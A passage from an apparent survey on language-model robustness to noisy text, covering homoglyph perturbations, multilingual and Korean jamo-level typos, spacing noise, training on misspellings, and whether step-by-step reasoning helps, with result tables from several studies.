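- Zhu and colleagues used samples of only 100 questions, so the exact size of each loss is uncertain.

The comparison is still a reason not to assume that a model that succeeds at one task will be robust on another. A model that scores high on restoring text also may not silently correct a typo while it works on a problem.

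Some apparent failures on noisy text have little to do with reading. *Token Constraint Decoding Improves Robustness on Question Answering for Large Language Models* (Yao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tests models on what it describes as human-readable noise, which is mainly irregular spacing, such as an extra space after the prompt word "Answer:". On a test of everyday knowledge, that extra space lowered the accuracy of a 3-billion-parameter Llama model from 62.1 to 34.3 per cent, and that of a 1-billion-parameter Gemma model from 43.0 per cent to zero.

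A model that guessed would score far above zero. The scoring program required an exact match, so the Gemma model was probably giving answers in a form that the program didn't accept. Yao and colleagues listed the permitted answers in the prompt and penalised all other tokens when the model chose its output. Together, these changes brought Llama back to 56.1 per cent and Gemma to over 40 without altering what either model had learned, which supports this explanation. The result is not evidence about Zéroe's segmentation perturbation, which joins words in the text itself.

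### Look-alikes in familiar questions

Models can also succeed on altered text by recognising its source. In *Homoglyph-based Adversarial Perturbation of Introductory Computer Science Theory Problems*, ChatGPT and Gemini correctly answered a well-known question about rational and irrational numbers even after the researchers had altered nearly every character, which would have made it hard for people to read. The models also answered correctly when the researchers deleted the word "rational" from the phrase "nonzero rational number", because they put the missing word back. The question appears in textbooks and on many websites, so the models had probably seen it in training.

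A familiar sentence is therefore a poor test of reading. A model may need only a few intact words to recall the whole text, and it may then ignore the character that makes the question different. The goal of a classic puzzle is to measure 4 gallons using an 8-gallon jug of water and two smaller jugs. The researchers replaced the 8 with a look-alike character that a person would read as a 6, but Gemini still solved the 8-gallon version.

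The researchers tried their method on 69 text-only homework questions, many from a standard discrete mathematics textbook. They reworded questions where necessary, inserted look-alikes and kept trying until the model failed:

| | ChatGPT | Gemini |
|---|---|---|
| Average attempts per question | 1.54 | 1.67 |
| Most attempts for one question | 5 | 12 |
| Average characters replaced per attempt | 3.09 | 3.01 |

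Every question eventually produced a failure, most within one or two attempts. But at least one failure involved no replaced characters, so the rewording alone seems to have been enough.

The researchers also defined failure strictly. In one example they counted as a failure, ChatGPT had to prove or disprove that the product of 7x and y is irrational, where x is a nonzero rational number and y is irrational. It didn't recognise the 7, which had been replaced with a look-alike character, and gave a proof for x times y instead. The statement is true in both cases, so checking only the verdict would have missed the error.

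More perturbation sometimes did less damage. When the researchers put the same look-alike of 7 in four places in a sum of fractions, ChatGPT treated it as π, a common factor, and used the right method. When they put it in only one place, ChatGPT treated it as a 1, as in the textbook version, and solved a different problem. A consistent substitution can therefore be easier to handle than a single one, at least in mathematics, where a symbol can stand for any value.

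### Typing errors in twelve languages

Most robustness tests use English, and their typos assume an English keyboard. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors*, built a generator called MulTypo that uses the keyboard layout of each of twelve languages. It works as follows:

1. Choose a word, favouring longer ones.
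2. Choose a position in the word, favouring the middle and end, where people make more typing errors.
3. Replace the letter with one from a neighbouring key, add a neighbouring letter, delete the letter, or swap two letters that a touch typist would type with different hands.

The generator skips numbers, whether in digits or words, so that a typo can't change a mathematics problem. This avoids one weakness of Zhu and colleagues' test.

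Participants judged whether the errors in 15 altered sentences looked natural. In English, they rated an average of 10.0 sentences from MulTypo as natural, compared with 4.8 from a generator that was not based on the keyboard. MulTypo also did better in ten of the other eleven languages.

Zhao and colleagues tested 18 open models with up to 13 billion parameters, altering 10, 40 or 70 per cent of the words. Each text could contain all four kinds of typing error but no other alterations, whereas Keller and colleagues' random settings could combine, for example, missing vowels with look-alike characters.

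How much typos lowered scores depended heavily on the task. With 10 per cent of the words altered, Qwen models' scores hardly changed on XNLI, a multilingual task like SNLI, but dropped from just over 50 to about 45 on questions about a passage. On school mathematics, Gemma models trained to follow instructions fell from about 48 to 33 with 40 per cent of the words altered. More worked examples in the prompt raised the models' scores but did not reduce the loss from typos.

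Every model scored lower than it did on clean text, but larger models lost less in two of the three families. At the lowest level, the largest Gemma model lost 3.7 per cent of its clean score, compared with 9.9 per cent for the smallest. The OLMo family showed a similar trend, but the largest and smallest Qwen models both lost 5.7 per cent.

The next table shows the percentage of the clean score that each family lost with 10 per cent of the words altered. A minus sign means that the score rose.

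| Language | Gemma | Qwen | OLMo |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | −2.0 | 5.6 | 3.0 |
| German | 1.5 | 4.0 | 6.4 |
| French | 2.8 | 3.3 | 6.3 |
| Greek | −0.2 | 6.5 | 5.1 |
| Russian | 11.9 | 4.7 | 15.8 |
| Arabic | 9.7 | 5.5 | 6.9 |
| Hindi | 9.4 | 10.0 | 8.6 |
| Bengali | 10.6 | 17.5 | 5.9 |

Zhao and colleagues conclude that models are more robust in languages that use the Latin alphabet and have plenty of training text. The table supports this only in part. English lost least in two model families, but in the Qwen family it lost more than German, French, Russian or Arabic. Greek held up well despite its different alphabet. Small differences between languages mean little, because the task affects the loss and not all languages had the same tasks. Hindi shows the clearest loss, at least 8.6 per cent in every family.

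### Errors inside Korean syllables

Tests in Korean need a different kind of typo because a Korean character is usually a syllable block made of several letters, called jamo. The block 감 ("gam") consists of ㄱ (g), ㅏ (a) and ㅁ (m), and a typist presses a key for each. A slip can therefore change part of a block, and a typo generator can't imitate this if it treats each block as one unit.

Lee and Lee (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Korean Jamo-Level Typographical Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models*, separately applied five kinds of error to 35,030 multiple-choice questions from Korean exams. They altered 5 to 25 per cent of the syllables (or spaces) in each question and left the answer options intact. The last column gives the average loss in percentage points, calculated from their results for four models with 2.4 to 7.8 billion parameters.

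| Error | Example | Accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|
| Letter replaced by a neighbouring key | 감 → 검 | 3.3 |
| Final consonant of a syllable deleted | 감 → 가 | 3.8 |
| Letter repeated | 나사 → 나ㅅ사 | 1.4 |
| Letters within a syllable reordered | 감 → ㄱㅁㅏ | 4.2 |
| Space deleted | 한국 사회 → 한국사회 | 0.2 |

Some of these errors leave loose letters, which are visibly wrong. Others produce a normal syllable. For example, deleting the final consonant of 감 turns 감기 ("a cold") into 가기 ("going"), so a spell-checker that examines one word at a time may miss the error.

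The average losses are larger than they look, because guessing would give 25 per cent on these questions and the models scored only 42 to 51 per cent on clean ones. At the highest level, the 7.8-billion-parameter EXAONE model lost up to 10.0 points from a clean score of 47.2, or about 45 per cent of its lead over guessing. Lee and Lee also tested two much larger models, Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite and Qwen3-235B, and again errors inside syllables did more damage than missing spaces.

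Lee and Lee suggest that the tokeniser recovers many of the missing word boundaries, as Eger and Benz did for RoBERTa. Another likely reason is that deleting spaces changes less of the text. One exam question, about the cost of tangible assets, has 14 syllables but only three spaces, so at the highest level the program would alter three syllables but delete only one space. Missing spaces may also have been common in the models' training data. In a large collection of real Korean errors, 43.5 per cent of those made on a keyboard involved a missing space.

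Running a Korean correction tool first did not solve the problem. Average accuracy on the altered questions changed by between −2.2 and +0.5 points, depending on the model and the error. The tool repaired some loose letters but left many normal-looking syllables unchanged. In one badly damaged question, it turned "accounting information" into "information", which reads fluently but omits the topic.

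### Why Chinese and Arabic need their own tests

Chinese has no spaces to delete, so *Multilingual HateCheck* had to replace its missing-spaces test for Mandarin. English-style keyboard typos don't apply either, because most people type Chinese by entering a word's pronunciation in Latin letters (Pinyin) and choosing from a list of characters. Zhao and colleagues left Chinese out for this reason. They suggest that a realistic typo generator would imitate mistakes in both the Pinyin and the choice of character.

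Phonetic respelling in Chinese replaces one valid character with another that has a different meaning, whereas English respelling usually creates a string that is not a word. For example, the characters 在 ("at") and 再 ("again") are both pronounced "zài", and people often confuse them. Lee and Lee note that Chinese spelling correctors already concentrate on characters that sound or look alike.

Arabic writing usually leaves out short vowels. The letters كتب can be read as "kataba" ("he wrote") or "kutub" ("books"), and readers decide from the context. Zéroe's disemvowelling has no direct equivalent in Arabic, because removing short vowels from ordinary text would change nothing. A test could instead remove the long vowels, which Arabic does write, or add the short-vowel marks and check whether a model trained mostly on text without them performs as well.

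Even ordinary typos may need different rules in Arabic, the only one of the twelve languages in which participants did not find MulTypo's errors more natural than the simpler generator's. They accepted 6.0 of 15 sentences from MulTypo and 6.6 from the other, a difference that could be due to chance. Zhao and colleagues conclude that their method may not capture every language equally well, so their Arabic results may not closely reflect the typos that Arabic speakers make.

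### Practice with misspellings

Large models train on huge amounts of internet text, which contains many misspellings. Cao and colleagues tested whether training on misspelled text helps by further training a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on Wikipedia text in three versions. One had fully shuffled words, another had swaps of two neighbouring letters after the first letter, much like ordinary typos, and the third was clean.

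Training on clean text made little difference on most tasks. Training on shuffled words helped on all of them, and the model could repair some fully shuffled text, which it couldn't do before. Training on swaps helped the model restore words whose first and last letters were in place about as much as training on fully shuffled words did, but it hardly improved the model's answers to questions. Exposure to ordinary typos can therefore teach a model to undo shuffles it wasn't trained on, but this doesn't show where GPT-4's ability came from. Cao and colleagues also mention GPT-4's size and possible training on deliberately damaged text.

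Zhao and colleagues suggest familiarity as one reason realistic typos do less harm than random ones. They tested a 4-billion-parameter Gemma model with errors from three sources and measured the percentage of school mathematics problems it solved.

| Source of errors | 10% of words | 40% of words | 70% of words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random letters | 46.9 | 26.0 | 12.0 |
| Wikipedia edit histories | 53.3 | 36.2 | 16.4 |
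| MulTypo | 53.8 | 42.7 | 38.8 |

At the highest level, the real errors from Wikipedia did much more harm than MulTypo's, though they should have done the least if familiarity were the whole explanation. One reason is that some of the Wikipedia errors replace a word with another that has a different meaning. MulTypo also leaves numbers unchanged, and if the other two sources did not, some of the altered problems would have had a different correct answer. The source of the errors therefore matters, but familiarity is only one possible reason.

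### Reasoning before answering

Many current models can write out intermediate steps before they answer, which lets them repair the text first. In one of Cao and colleagues' examples, GPT-4 unscrambled a mathematics problem before solving it. With step-by-step answers, its accuracy on mathematics problems fell only from 66.9 to 64.2 per cent when the researchers shuffled the letters in every word, while GPT-3.5-turbo's fell from 52.8 to 29.9 per cent. Since both models reasoned in steps, the difference most likely came from GPT-4's greater ability to restore the text.

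Lee and Lee compared answers with and without reasoning. The table shows accuracy on clean questions and on questions with reordered letters inside syllables.

| Model | Clean, direct answer | Clean, reasoning | Reordered, direct answer | Reordered, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EXAONE-2.4B | 41.9 | 45.2 | 38.4 | 41.1 |
| EXAONE-7.8B | 47.2 | 49.7 | 41.4 | 44.8 |
| A.X-Light | 49.5 | 57.1 | 46.2 | 52.1 |
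| Qwen3-4B | 50.5 | 53.7 | 46.4 | 47.5 |

Reasoning raised every score, and Lee and Lee call it the most effective remedy they tried. But in three of the four models, it helped more with clean exam questions than with ones containing typos, so the gap between the two grew. For Qwen3-4B, the gap went from 4.1 to 6.2 points.

Reasoning did help models answer some damaged questions. Lee and Lee found that a simple classifier could detect typos from a model's internal vectors, and they used it to switch on reasoning only for the questions it flagged. They looked at the 7,311 questions that all four models had answered correctly when clean, where reasoning could help only by undoing the damage. At the highest level of damage, models scored up to 2.3 points higher when the classifier chose which questions to reason about than when the same number were chosen at random. Warning the models that the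 text might contain typos did little on the exam questions, and on clean mathematics problems it lowered Qwen3-4B's accuracy from 34.0 to 18.0 per cent.

Reasoning seems to have made GPT-5.4 more vulnerable to keyboard typos. Zhu and colleagues found that typos lowered its score by an average of 14.7 points with reasoning turned up, compared with 9.3 in standard mode. They think a longer chain of reasoning carries an early misreading through more steps instead of correcting it. They may be right, but the largest loss from keyboard typos, 23 points, was on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most plausible continuation of a text, which doesn't normally need many steps. If GPT-5.4 had 100 questions per benchmark, as GPT-4o did, the two modes differ by about 22 answers in 400. A larger sample with recorded reasoning would show whether the model misread the damaged words or restored them correctly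 and then made a different mistake.
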